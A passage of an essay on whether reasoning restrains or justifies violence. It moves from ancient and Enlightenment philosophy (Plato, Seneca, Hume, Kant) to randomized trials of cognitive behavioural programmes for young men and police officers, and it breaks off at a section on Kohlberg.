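# Can Reason Restrain Violence, or Does It Justify It?

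## What the question means, and what philosophers have answered

People have argued since antiquity about whether reasoning restrains violence or supplies excuses for it, and the question is now debated in philosophy, psychology and the study of crime and war. Reasoning can do either in a small quarrel. Suppose a man in a crowded bar is shoved from behind and spills his drink down his shirt. He turns round, sees a stranger half smiling, and makes a fist. Before he swings, he may think that the room is packed, that somebody probably pushed the stranger too, and that a wet shirt isn't worth a broken jaw. Or he may think that the smile shows the stranger meant it, that a man who gets away with this will do it to someone else, and that everyone watching would say the stranger deserved to be hit. The first set of thoughts leads him to lower his hand, while the second leads him to hit the stranger,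 perhaps harder than he would have without thinking, because he now believes he is right. It is also possible that his arm was already moving and the thoughts came only afterwards.

### The terms

Aggression is behaviour meant to harm someone who wants to avoid it, and violence is its severe physical form. An insult is aggression without violence. An accidental shove is not aggression at all, so the man in the bar has to decide whether the stranger shoved him on purpose. If he hits the stranger in the heat of the moment, his violence is impulsive. If he finds out where the stranger lives and goes there later with a hammer, it is premeditated, meaning that he planned it to reach a goal. More thought could plausibly prevent an impulsive blow, but a premeditated one seems to require a good deal of thought.

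Deliberation is the slow, conscious weighing of reasons. Psychologists contrast it with intuition, which is fast, automatic judgement, such as that a face looks hostile or an act is disgusting. Moral reasoning is consciously working out, step by step, what is right or wrong to do.

Reasoning can go wrong in several ways. Rationalisation is giving reasons for a judgement or act that those reasons did not produce, as when the man hits first and tells himself afterwards that he was protecting the other customers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that most moral reasoning is of this kind. Motivated reasoning is searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, as when the man looks hard at the smile and ignores the crowd. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people keep their moral standards from applying to their own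 harmful acts, as when the man tells himself that he barely touched the other man. Moral licensing is behaving worse after behaving well, or after others have seen one behave well.

Someone with a moral motive for violence wants to harm a person because the harm seems right or obligatory, and so needs no excuse. Such wishes often depend on whether the target belongs to the in-group, the people someone counts as his own, or to an out-group, the people he counts as other. Dehumanisation, which means regarding or describing people as less than human, goes further than this division.

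Researchers report how much any of this matters as an effect size. To compare two groups they mostly use *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose that men who took an anger-control course got into three fights a year on average, that similar men who did not take it got into four, and that the standard deviation was two. Then *d* is 0.5 in the course's favour. The statistic *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples and can be read the same way. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both groups follow a bell curve, the average member of one group is ahead of 58 per cent of the other group when *d* is 0.2, and ahead of 79 per cent when *d* is 0.8.

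The other common measure, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities go together across people. An *r* of −0.2 between skill in moral reasoning and aggression would mean better reasoners tend to be slightly less aggressive. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation the two have in common, here 4 per cent. An *r* of 0.1 is about as strong as a *d* of 0.2. Even from a large *r*, we can't tell which quantity causes the other, or whether some other factor drives both.

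### Plato, Aristotle and Seneca on governing anger

Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces the idea that reason and passion fight, and that reason deserves to win, at least as far back as Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. In Paul Shorey's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates starts from the rule that nothing can act in opposite ways toward the same object at the same time with the same part of itself. An archer seems to push and pull his bow at once, but one hand pushes and the other pulls. Some thirsty people refuse to drink. Something in them tells them to drink and something forbids it, so by the rule these must be two different parts of the soul. Plato calls one part rational, because it calculates, and the other appetitive, because it hungers and thirsts.

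Socrates's companion Glaucon guesses that anger belongs with the appetites, and Socrates answers with a story. Leontius was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed corpses lying at the place of public execution. He wanted to look, and the wish disgusted him. He covered his head and held out for a while, then ran up to the bodies with staring eyes and cursed his eyes, telling them to take their fill. Socrates concludes that anger cannot be one of the desires, since Leontius was angry with his own desire. The argument requires only that Leontius struggled. Because he gave in, his story doesn't show that anger prevails when it serves reason.

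Plato then says that a decent man who thinks he is in the wrong cannot get very angry at whoever makes him suffer for it. But a man who thinks someone has wronged him seethes, and will not give up until he wins, or dies, or reason calms him as a shepherd calls back a dog. On this account, anger follows a judgement about justice and naturally sides with reason unless a bad upbringing has corrupted it. In a footnote, Shorey contrasts this with Euripides' Medea, who understands the evil she is about to do but finds her anger stronger than her deliberations, and kills her children.

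Plato's own example from Homer is awkward too. To show that reason and anger are distinct, he cites Odysseus striking his breast and scolding his heart. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus does this to stop himself from immediately killing the maidservants who are sleeping with his wife's suitors. He resists the impulse, but two books later he has them killed with premeditation.

Aristotle wanted people to control their anger rather than get rid of it. In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he praises the man who is angry at the right things, with the right people, and for the right length of time, and he thinks it slavish to put up with insults to oneself or one's friends. In Book 7 he explains how anger goes wrong, comparing it to a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole order, and to a dog that barks at a knock before looking to see whether it is a friend. Reason or imagination tells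 a man that someone has insulted him, and without checking, he acts as if he had reasoned that one must fight anything of that sort. Aristotle thinks worse of people who plot than of people who lose their temper, and criminal law similarly punishes murder more heavily than manslaughter. In the same chapter he says that a bad human being will do ten thousand times as much evil as a beast, because it can misuse reason, which beasts lack.

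The Roman Stoic Seneca rejected the idea that anger can be useful. In *On Anger*, he quotes Aristotle as recommending that the mind employ anger as a foot soldier and never as the general. Seneca replies that if anger listens to reason, it is no longer anger, since defiance is its defining trait, and if it does not listen, it is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal for retreat. The disagreement is partly about a word, because Aristotle would still call the obedient kind anger. But Seneca also makes a factual claim that an angry mind soon passes a point where it can no longer respond to reasons, like a man who has jumped off a cliff and cannot decide halfway down to fall more slowly.

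Seneca's account of how people lose control of their anger is the most useful part of the book. It begins with an involuntary jolt at the impression of an injury, which people can no more prevent than blinking when fingers dart at their eyes. Then comes a thought that is voluntary but not yet stubborn: I should be avenged, since he has harmed me. Last comes a desire for vengeance whether or not it is appropriate. Seneca writes that the second stage is born from deliberation and that deliberation can remove it. So reasoning helps to produce anger, since a creature that could not form the idea of a wrong, and of a duty to avenge it, could not be angry in his sense. Reasoning can also remove the anger, but only in the short time before the last stage.

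That is why Seneca recommends delay, which he calls the greatest remedy in an older translation, Standard Ebooks' *On Anger*. He argues that anger comes from believing someone has injured us, and that this belief needs checking. A judge deciding a dispute over a small sum would want witnesses and hear both sides, he observes, so we should not condemn a friend on the spot. After an hour, some wrongs seem less serious and others disappear. The Greek essayist Plutarch agreed about the timing. In *De cohibenda ira*, his essay on restraining anger, he wrote that good advice has little effect when passions are at their height, and that anger shuts the mind out of the house and bolts the door.

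Seneca's own stories show the limits of delay. Socrates told a slave, "I would strike you, were I not angry", and put off the punishment until he was calmer. Plato once noticed that he had raised his hand in anger and held it there. Another time he asked Speusippus to beat a slave for him, because in his rage he would have beaten the man more than he ought. The angry man held back each time, but the slave could still expect a beating. Seneca even allows that if delay achieves nothing else, it will at least make the later act *look* like the product of mature deliberation.

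Seneca gives a grimmer example. A Roman commander, Gnaeus Piso, condemned a soldier to death for returning from leave without his comrade, because he assumed the soldier had murdered him. The soldier was about to be beheaded when the comrade appeared. The centurion in charge stopped the execution and brought both men back to Piso, who ordered all three to die: the soldier because he had already been condemned, the comrade because he had caused that condemnation, and the centurion because he had disobeyed an order. Seneca comments that Piso found three charges because he could find no crime, which makes the case a clear example of rationalisation.

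Seneca blames violence on anger and holds reason innocent, but a page later he says a calm ruler may, when necessary, wipe out whole families of the state's enemies, including wives and children, without grinding his teeth. Elsewhere he counts drowning weak or deformed infants as an act of reason. A reader who follows his advice perfectly will commit fewer assaults in anger, but nothing in it stops him from killing people he has calmly decided need to be killed.

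### Hume's argument that reason cannot oppose a passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume called it a mistake to think of reason and passion as in combat. He set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act or oppose a passion. His argument, in numbered steps, goes roughly like this:

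1. Reasoning comes in two kinds: working out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and working out from experience what causes what.
2. Working out relations between ideas never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes.
3. Learning that one thing causes another moves a person only if he already cares about one of them.
4. So reasoning alone never moves anyone to act (from 1, 2 and 3).
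5. Only a contrary impulse can stop or slow the impulse of a passion.
6. Anything that could supply such a contrary impulse could also, with no passion in its way, move someone to act.
7. So reasoning alone can never stop or slow a passion (from 4, 5 and 6).

Hume therefore concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". If the man in the bar lowers his fist, Hume would say that another passion stopped him, perhaps fear of the police or benevolence. People mistake many passions for reason because they are calm and cause no disorder in the mind. Hume counts benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and resentment among these calm passions. Including resentment lets him explain premeditated revenge rather well. A man who has quietly nursed a grudge for a year may feel entirely reasonable as he buys the hammer, but on Hume's account a passion has moved him from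 start to finish.

Hume supports this with a claim about what passions are. A belief represents the world and can therefore be false. Anger, he argues, represents nothing. It refers to another object no more than being thirsty does, or being more than five feet high. Since only things that represent can be true or false, he concludes that anger cannot contradict reason. This is the weakest part of his case, because people are angry *at* someone *about* something. Seneca's account fits that much better, since it treats the judgement "he wronged me" as part of the anger itself. If Seneca is right, anger can be mistaken in the same way beliefs can.

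Even so, Hume thinks reason can correct a passion in two ways. It can show that the passion rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly thinks delicious, or that the means a person has chosen will not get him what he wants. Hume writes that once the person sees either mistake, the passion yields without any opposition. Reason can find no other fault with a passion, so on this view a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reasoning.

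### Kant's reply

Kant denied step 4. In the *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals* (1786), usually called the *Groundwork* in English, he argues that reason produces its own motive, which he calls respect for the moral law. He expects the objection that respect is just another feeling. He grants that it is a feeling, but replies that, unlike inclination and fear, which come to us through outside influence, respect is "self-woven" because it comes from a concept of reason, the awareness that one's will stands under a law. Someone can therefore do what the law requires even when every inclination opposes it.

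The law in question is a test in which a person asks whether he could will that the rule he is acting on become a universal law. Kant's example is a man in difficulties who wants to make a promise he does not mean to keep. If everybody made such promises, nobody would believe them, so nobody could act on the rule. The man in the bar would have to ask whether he could will that everyone strike whoever they suspect of an insult, including when they suspect him.

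Hume would answer that the test does not move a person unless he already cares about passing it. Kant thinks that every rational being does care, and not because of any inclination. It is hard to tell from people's behavior whether Hume or Kant is right, and Kant admits this. He writes that it is absolutely impossible to establish from experience a single case in which someone certainly acted from duty alone, since even the strictest self-examination may miss a secret impulse of self-love. The man who walks out of the bar telling himself that violence is wrong may have left because he was afraid of the stranger. Kant does not think this undermines his view, because reason commands what ought to happen whether or not anyone has ever done it. But it does make people's own reports of their motives, however sincere, poor evidence of how reasoning affects violence.

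Kant also doubts that reason's influence is always good. He thinks that because duty demands a lot and promises our inclinations nothing in return, we develop a "natural dialectic", a propensity to argue speciously against the strict laws of duty, to doubt their validity or at least their strictness, and to fit them to what we already wanted. John Callanan, in *Kant on Misology and the Natural Dialectic* (2019), reads this as an account of moral self-deception, by which people undermine their own ordinary grasp of what morality demands. A man does this when he decides that hitting is wrong in general but that this stranger has forfeited the usual protection. He need not be stupid or uneducated, since Kant observes that ordinary people become quite subtle when they quibble with their consciences.

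### Why Hume's argument does not settle the practical question

Suppose Hume is right on every step. The man in the bar wants to hurt whoever shoved him on purpose, and no argument can oppose that wish. Then a friend points out that a drunk had fallen against the stranger and knocked him into the man. The man still wants to hurt anyone who shoves him on purpose, but he now sees that nobody did, so he lowers his fist. Reasoning has stopped a blow without opposing a passion, by changing a belief that the passion depended on. The stranger is spared whether we say that reason restrained the man or that his anger no longer had a target.

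Reasoning about facts and means can also encourage violence. The friend might instead report that the stranger has been boasting all week about doing this, or mention that a bottle works better than a fist, and both claims may be true.

Piso is a counterexample to what Hume seems to suggest, that correcting a false belief automatically ends the anger based on it. Piso was angry because he believed a soldier had murdered his comrade, and when the comrade appeared in person, Piso became angrier. Hume could reply that this was a new passion with a new object, since three men had now shown Piso to be wrong before his whole camp. That reply saves Hume's theory but gives up the prediction that correcting the belief will calm the person. Correcting a false belief ends anger only when the anger depends on that belief, and nobody can tell by reflection alone how often it does.

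If the man's belief is true and the stranger did it on purpose, the facts give him no reason to stop, and only the question of means remains. Hume describes a resentment that desires another person's harm "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". Someone in that state may swing even if he believes he will go to prison for it.

### What evidence would have to show

To find out whether reasoning restrained or encouraged a violent act, a researcher must first establish that the reasoning came before the act. Much testimony about violence can't show this, because interviewers collect it afterwards, when people have had time to compose an explanation. That can take only minutes, as it did for Piso with his three reasons. A better method is to measure how people reason, or teach them a habit of thought, and then count their fights over the following years.

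The reasoning must also have changed the act. Some people who deliberate and then walk away would have walked away anyway, so a study needs to compare them with similar people who did not deliberate, ideally by assigning training in deliberation at random. It needs to measure violent acts as well as opinions, since a person can condemn hitting on a questionnaire and still hit someone. It also has to separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of anything that accompanies it, such as the passage of time. Seneca recommends delay partly because time reveals the truth and partly because the first anger subsides, and a man who counts to ten may calm down without reasoning at all.

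Even a study that is otherwise sound can easily be wrong about whether reasoning reduces or increases violence. Steven Pinker argues that reasoning has helped to reduce violence over the centuries, while the opposite view is that educated people simply find better grounds for killing. A study that followed Odysseus only on the night he held back from killing the maids would have recorded a success, but missed the next day, when his son killed them on his orders. Researchers need to count violence for long enough to include later attacks, and widely enough to include those that others carry out on the angry person's behalf.

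## Slowing down before acting: trials with young men and police officers

Seneca told angry people to wait. Since 2009, researchers have tested a fuller version of that advice by teaching young men and police officers to pause and reconsider, then counting arrests, fights and uses of force over the following months or years. In each trial, researchers chose who got the teaching by lottery, so the groups differed only by chance at the start.

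Most of the programmes borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a long-standing treatment for depression and anxiety. In CBT, people learn to notice their automatic thoughts, check whether those thoughts are accurate, and practise responding in other ways.

### How a pause could prevent a fight

Suppose a boy at school sees a classmate walk off with his headphones. The theory behind the programmes breaks down what happens next roughly like this:

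1. The classmate takes the headphones, which is the provocation.
2. The boy interprets this at once, without choosing to: he thinks he can push me around.
3. If the boy has had the training, he notices that he has jumped to a conclusion, and he pauses.
4. He considers other interpretations. The classmate may be joking, or may have picked up the wrong pair. He also considers that he is in a school corridor and not on the street.
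5. He responds to the interpretation he now finds most likely, perhaps by asking for the headphones back.

An untrained boy may go straight from step 2 to a punch.

*Preventing Youth Violence* (2018), from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, doubts that such a boy lacks self-control or social skills, because teenagers in dangerous neighbourhoods depend on social skills every day. Fighting over a small theft can even be sensible there, since a boy who lets it pass may become known as an easy target. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the programmes help boys ask whether an automatic response suits the situation they are in. Everyone relies on automatic responses, and they mostly work. But Heller and colleagues think poor boys have to cope with more varied situations, so a response that works in one place more often backfires in another.

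Counsellors teach this mainly through exercises. In one called the Fist, a boy has to get an object from his partner. Many boys try force. The counsellor then asks questions until it becomes clear that the partner would have handed the object over if asked calmly. In another, two rows of boys hold a long plastic pipe on their outstretched index fingers and try to lower it to the floor without any finger losing contact. Everyone presses up slightly to keep contact, so the pipe rises, and the boys start blaming each other for something they are all doing. Boys also act out a quarrel over an unpaid ten-dollar loan, then discuss what might have led to a better ending.

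The counsellors never tell boys not to fight, because they accept that in some of these neighbourhoods a boy may have to. The programme could therefore fully meet its own aims even if a boy stops to think and then decides to fight.

### Becoming a Man in Chicago

The Chicago nonprofit Youth Guidance designed the exercises above for Becoming a Man, a programme that takes boys out of class for an hour a week in groups of about eight. In the two trials that Heller and colleagues published, while the programme ran, taking part cut arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 per cent and all arrests by 28 to 35 per cent.

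These percentages describe the boys who attended. The lottery decided only who got an offer, and about half of the boys with an offer never attended. Suppose police arrested ten of every hundred boys without an offer and nine of every hundred with one, and only fifty of the second hundred attended. The method assumes that an unused offer changes nothing, so the whole difference comes from those fifty. The average effect on the boys who attended is therefore twice the effect of an offer.

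Within a year or so of the programme's end, boys who had taken part still had fewer arrests, but the gap had shrunk and could easily have been due to chance. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) summarises this follow-up before presenting its own trial from Liberia.

The results also became less impressive when the Crime Lab added two more trials, for a total of 9,804 pupils. Across all four, the fall in violent-crime arrests among participants ranges from 19 to 37 per cent, depending on how the researchers combine the years. Only the larger figure is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. The trials differ a good deal:

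| Trial | Boys | Took part, of those offered a place | Average sessions per participant | Arrested before the trial | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–10, 18 schools | 2,740 | 49% | 11 | about a third | Favourable; violent-crime arrests down 45% |
| 2013–15, 9 schools | 2,064 | 52% | 24 | about a quarter | Favourable |
| 2013–15, 12 schools that also tested maths tutoring | 2,633 | 50% | 29 | about 20% | No benefit, or harm, for both arrests and schooling |
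| 2014–15, new entrants at the schools in both 2013–15 trials | 2,367 | 31% | not given | about 20% | Mixed: fewer arrests, worse schooling, mostly not significant |

Heller and colleagues had published only the two favourable trials, so the journal article alone gives a rosier picture than the data support.

It is unclear why the trial with maths tutoring went badly. Its participants attended the most sessions, so poor attendance isn't the reason. The researchers checked whether the tutoring had interfered and do not think it had. Neither differences between the boys nor how well counsellors delivered the sessions explained the result. A few schools with extreme results in particular years pull the estimate down, and the margin of error is wide. The schools in this trial were perhaps better organised than the others and in safer neighbourhoods, so the boys in the control group may have had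 more help already, or less need of it. This would fit the theory, since boys who seldom need a street response have less to gain from reconsidering it. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and as of the 2018 report they had not confirmed it.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The Liberian trial recruited older and more dangerous people and followed them for much longer. In Monrovia, six years after the end of the country's civil wars, a local nonprofit approached men it knew or suspected were active in crime. The 999 who joined were 25 years old on average. A public draw assigned half of them to eight weeks of group therapy, held three times a week for three to four hours. The facilitators, mostly former fighters or criminals who had often been through a similar programme, taught the men to manage anger, plan ahead, and dress and behave like ordinary members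 of society. After the therapy ended, a surprise draw gave half of all the men $200 in cash, so some got therapy alone, some cash alone, some both and some neither.

The researchers' index of antisocial behaviour combines drug selling, stealing, fighting, carrying a weapon, arrests, hostile attitudes and domestic abuse. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group scored below (−) or above (+) the men who got neither.

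| Time since the programme | Therapy only | Cash only | Therapy and cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| One year | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.25 |
| Ten years | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

The trial's one-year results favored combining therapy with money. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan 2017) reported that therapy alone had helped at first but that the effect then faded, much as in Chicago. The researchers asked scholars who had cited that paper to forecast the ten-year results. Thirty replied, and almost all of them expected therapy alone to have no effect by then. They were probably wrong. If therapy alone did nothing, chance would produce a difference as large as the ten-year one about six times in a hundred, which just misses the usual standard of five. Blattman and colleagues think the disappointing one-year result for therapy alone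 may have been noise. The effect of the combined treatment meets the standard at all three follow-ups.

Nearly all of the benefit went to the worst offenders. Among the quarter of men with the highest scores at the start, therapy alone lowered the index by 0.91 standard deviations after ten years, and therapy with cash lowered it by 1.25. The effect on everyone else was close to zero.

The effect on violence itself is less clear, because the index mixes violence with theft and drug dealing. The largest change was in thefts and robberies. Men who got neither treatment reported about 1.8 in two weeks, and men who had therapy reported about one fewer. Therapy alone also cut the share of men carrying a weapon, usually a knife, from about 13 per cent to about 6 per cent. Fights became somewhat less frequent and severe, by 0.14 standard deviations with therapy alone and 0.13 with both treatments,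 but neither change was quite statistically significant. Abuse of partners did not clearly change. By the ten-year survey, 103 of the 999 men had died. About a quarter of these deaths were violent, mostly killings by mobs who suspected the men of theft. Neither treatment reduced the risk of a violent death.

All of these outcomes rely on what the men told interviewers, and Liberia has no usable records of arrests or crimes to check them against. A man who has spent eight weeks hearing that robbery is wrong may be more reluctant to admit to it. To test for this at the one-year survey, a Liberian researcher spent several days with each of 240 men, gained their trust, and judged whether they had recently stolen, gambled, used marijuana or been homeless. His judgements matched the survey answers about 80 per cent of the time, and the men who had therapy were no more likely than others to under-report.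 That's reassuring about theft, but the check didn't cover fighting, and nobody repeated it at ten years. The researchers also point out that therapy had little effect on some things the facilitators had stressed most, such as condemning crime, which would be surprising if the men were just repeating what they had been taught.

### Mentors outside school

Becoming a Man reaches only boys who come to school, while Choose to Change, a six-month programme in Chicago, looks for young people who may have stopped attending. Each participant spends about eight hours a week with a mentor, who helps with practical matters such as food and transport and goes with them to group CBT sessions. *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention* (Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,074 young people, half of whom had been victims of a crime and 35 per cent of whom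 had already been arrested. Of those offered a place, 62 per cent took it.

Over the next two years, police arrested roughly 12 per cent of the young people offered the programme for a violent offence, against roughly 16 per cent of the others, a reduction of 23 per cent. This figure includes those who turned the offer down, which is partly why it is smaller than the Chicago school figures. The share arrested for any offence was 18 per cent lower among everyone offered the programme, and 31 per cent lower among those who took part. After four years it was still 12 per cent lower among everyone offered the programme. The police stopped the two groups equally often, which suggests that participants had changed their behaviour and had not merely got better at avoiding the police.

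Before the trial, the researchers had named total arrests as their main measure of crime, but the number of arrests did not clearly fall. The programme seems to have kept some young people from being arrested, while doing little to reduce repeat arrests among the rest.

### Police officers

An officer who meets a stranger in the street has to go through the same steps as the boy with the headphones, but usually faster and while carrying a gun. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023; journal version 2025) describes an officer who comes across a large man shouting in a dark alley with something shiny in his hand. The officer may take it for a weapon and shoot, though it could be a phone. In the paper's other example, a teenager throws a bottle into the street and runs when an officer shouts. The officer may assume he is guilty of something worse, chase him, and arrest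 him for obstruction, even though he ran only because he was frightened.

Situational Decision-making, or Sit-D, is a police training course that takes sixteen hours over four sessions. Officers learn to recognise stressful situations and the errors that go with them, such as assuming the worst, taking behaviour personally, and looking only for evidence that confirms a first impression. They practise separating what they saw from what they inferred, and asking themselves, "What else could I be missing?" They also respond to life-size figures on a screen, controlled by a trainer, and then review their decisions.

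The researchers randomly assigned 1,059 Chicago officers to Sit-D and 1,011 to a comparison group that took other police courses. According to *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), a summary by the research network J-PAL, over the next four months the comparison officers used non-lethal force about 38 times per 1,000 officers a month, and the trained officers about 29 times. This 23 per cent difference is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, but not at the usual 5. The evidence on arrests is firmer. Discretionary arrests, for offences such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, fell from about 37 to 28 per 1,000 officers a month. Almost all of the fall came from arrests of Black people, although the course did not focus on race.

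Officers trained to stop and think were as active as the comparison group on a combined measure that included traffic stops and gun recoveries, and they took half as many days off for injuries (0.6 a month against 1.2). In simulations they were better at telling who was dangerous. They were more likely to shoot a person who posed a direct threat but did not shoot more often overall.

The training's effects on the street weakened over the year, and by the later months the researchers could not distinguish the fall in force from zero. They also could not tell whether the training affected killings by police, because the officers in the trial used lethal force only 20 times in total in the year after the training.

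### What did the work

All these programmes teach several things at once, so a fall in arrests doesn't by itself show that anyone reflected. A boy may stay out of trouble because a grown man takes an interest in him every week.

The best attempt to observe reflection directly came after the first year of one of the favourable Chicago trials. Researchers gave 490 boys from its schools $10 each and told them over a walkie-talkie that an unseen partner, who did not in fact exist, had decided to take $6 of it. Each boy then said how much he wanted to take in return, while a researcher quietly timed him. When boys could answer at once, those in the control group took 1.1 seconds on average, and Becoming a Man participants took about 86 per cent longer. When the researchers made everyone wait 30 seconds first, by giving them a word puzzle or asking them to rate the partner's selfishness, the gap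 shrank by more than half. The programme therefore seems to lengthen the pause, but only by about one second, and participants took back just as much money as the control group.

The Crime Lab had made no clear prediction about how much money the boys would take back, since counsellors don't preach against retaliation, and it argues that the result is evidence against a general increase in kindness. This is a reasonable interpretation, given that taking money back cost the boys nothing and carried no risk of being hit. But the programme may also have made boys think for a second longer and then do what they were going to do anyway, and the game cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. A survey of 1,238 boys in the first year after the programme ended did not help either, because nothing it measured changed significantly, including the two habits the theory emphasises, acting automatically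 and stepping back from one's own point of view.

Sit-D provides better evidence, because its researchers measured the fourth step in the list above. Four months after the training, they showed officers an ambiguous video in which a driver jumps out of his car during a police stop. Trained officers thought of more varied explanations, including that the driver might need help. When shown an ambiguous photograph, they remembered more details that contradicted their own interpretation. They also finished the photograph task faster than the comparison officers. This suggests that the useful part of slowing down is looking for a second explanation, which may take very little extra time with practice.

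The officers had no mentors, so a mentor's attention is not essential. Heller and colleagues found no sign that such attention, or improvements in social skills or self-control, explained the school results, though they admit that their data on such questions "are not ideal". Mentoring could explain a great deal in Choose to Change, where the average participant went to nine therapy sessions and spent eight hours a week with a mentor, and no group got only therapy or only mentoring.

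Practice is a plausible reason why some effects last. Blattman and colleagues found that the $200 grants raised the men's incomes for only a few months, because thieves, officials and bad luck destroyed most of the small businesses they started. Yet the men who had both therapy and money were still behaving better a year later. The researchers suggest that the money gave the men time to practise, because they could afford food, housing and decent clothes and didn't have to go back to robbery as soon as the therapy ended. Similarly, a Choose to Change mentor can remind a participant of a skill in the middle of a real quarrel. The ten-year figures weaken this explanation, because the men who had therapy without cash had nearly caught up with those who had both. But they do not refute it, since the men without grants could also have practised over those ten years.

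The Liberian facilitators put much of their effort into giving the men a new identity. The researchers looked for one in the men's attitudes to crime, their group activities and their clothes, and found no clear change after one year or ten, though they warn that identity is hard to measure. Patience changed most clearly among men who had both therapy and cash. The researchers measured it partly with games for real money, and after ten years those men gave more weight to the future, by 0.25 standard deviations. This is a kind of reasoning about consequences, and it has little to do with judging whether the other man meant the insult.

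### Delay without any teaching

A handgun waiting period comes close to testing Seneca's remedy of delay on its own, because it makes a buyer wait a few days for the gun and teaches him nothing. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared American states before and after they changed their waiting-period laws, from 1970 onwards. They estimated that the laws reduce gun homicides by about 17 per cent. A federal law that came into force in 1994 temporarily imposed a wait on states that had none, and homicides fell there too.

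If the estimate is right, many killers would not have killed had they been made to wait a few days. But this doesn't show that they would have used the days to reason. Their anger might have faded, the person they wanted to shoot might have left town, or a second trip to the shop might have put them off. The federal law also brought in background checks, whose effect is hard to separate from that of the wait. And states choose their own gun laws, often along with other measures against crime, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial.

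Both the waiting periods and the trials make more sense if most serious violence is impulsive. The economist Jens Ludwig, who worked on the Becoming a Man trials, argues in *Unforgiving Places* (2025) that it is. He says most American shootings begin as arguments that turn deadly because someone has a gun, and few are robberies or calculated moves in a drug war. He therefore rejects the theories that shooters are bad people whom only the threat of prison can deter, or that poverty drives them to crime for money. He compares two neighbouring parts of Chicago's South Side, Greater Grand Crossing and South Shore. They have the same gun laws and similar levels of poverty, but Greater Grand Crossing has about twice as many shootings per person. Ludwig's explanation is that South Shore has busier streets, with more shops and fewer empty lots, so someone is more often around to interrupt a quarrel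 before it escalates.

A passer-by who steps between two quarrelling men gives them a pause they didn't take themselves. But the killings that statistics attribute to arguments aren't all impulsive. They include the case of a man who loses a quarrel on Friday, borrows a gun on Saturday and shoots his rival on Sunday, after two days to think about it.

### When the violence is planned

Thinking longer may not stop someone who attacks because he gains by it, or because he believes it is right. Psychologists have studied the first case with a game in which one player attacks and the other defends. In *Neurocognitive Underpinnings of Aggressive Predation in Economic Contests* (Rojek-Giffin, Lebreton and colleagues, 2020), each player starts with €10 and secretly decides how much to spend on the contest. Neither gets back what he spends. If the attacker spends more than the defender, he takes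 everything the defender has left. Otherwise each keeps what he didn't spend. So if the attacker spends €5 and the defender €3, the attacker ends up with €12, his own remaining €5 plus the defender's €7.

Neither player has a single best choice, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. Players who care only about their own money and calculate perfectly would vary their spending at random, according to certain odds. The attacker would then attack in about 60 per cent of rounds, so perfect reasoning with no concern for the other player doesn't lead to peace.

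Real players spend more than this on both attack and defence. About 30 per cent of attacks succeed, and the two sides together waste roughly 40 per cent of their wealth. *Psychological Constraints on Aggressive Predation in Economic Contests* (De Dreu, Giacomantonio and colleagues, 2019) examined the role of deliberation by measuring how long players took to decide and, in one experiment, also giving them a mental burden. Players who decided quickly, or with their minds partly occupied, attacked with more force but no more often. Neither speed nor mental burden was related to how much players spent on defence. Players who deliberated more won fewer contests but ended up richer, because they wasted less. Players with more empathy or more concern for other people's welfare attacked less often and with less force.

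Attackers also seem to reason more deeply about their opponents than defenders do. Rojek-Giffin and colleagues put 27 men in a brain scanner, had each play both attacker and defender, and estimated how many layers of "I think that you think" best explained their choices. A level-0 player spends at random, a level-1 player picks the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on. The men played at about level 4 as attackers and level 3 as defenders. The sample is small and the estimate depends on the model, but the difference makes sense because an attacker gains by predicting when the defender's guard is down.

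One finding suggests that reasoning can also reduce the number of attacks. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region at the front of the brain that people use for self-control and for taking another's perspective, players attacked more often and, when attacking, were worse at tracking what their rivals had done before. Their defence did not change. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021), in *Political games of attack and defence*, report this alongside the results on quick decisions and conclude that limited mental capacity may lead to more aggressive and less well-judged attacks. This would make sense if some players attack because they have not worked out that they will probably lose, but the same reasoning should favour an attack that is likely to succeed.

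A game for a few euros, which the experimenters presented to players as an "Investment Task", is very different from a robbery. The Liberian trial is closer, and its therapy had the largest effect on theft and robbery, which people often plan. So a programme that teaches men to think can reduce planned crime, at least among men who come to care more about the future. We don't know how much of the reduction was in violent crime, because the researchers counted armed robbery together with pickpocketing.

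## Whether better moral reasoning goes with less aggression

The Chicago and Liberian programmes spent more time on first impressions and consequences than on whether it would be right to hit someone. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral problems in the 1950s. He thought that people's reasoning about what is right improves in a fixed order of stages, and he wanted to know whether this improvement helps them resist taking part in atrocities such as those of the Nazis.

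### Kohlberg's levels

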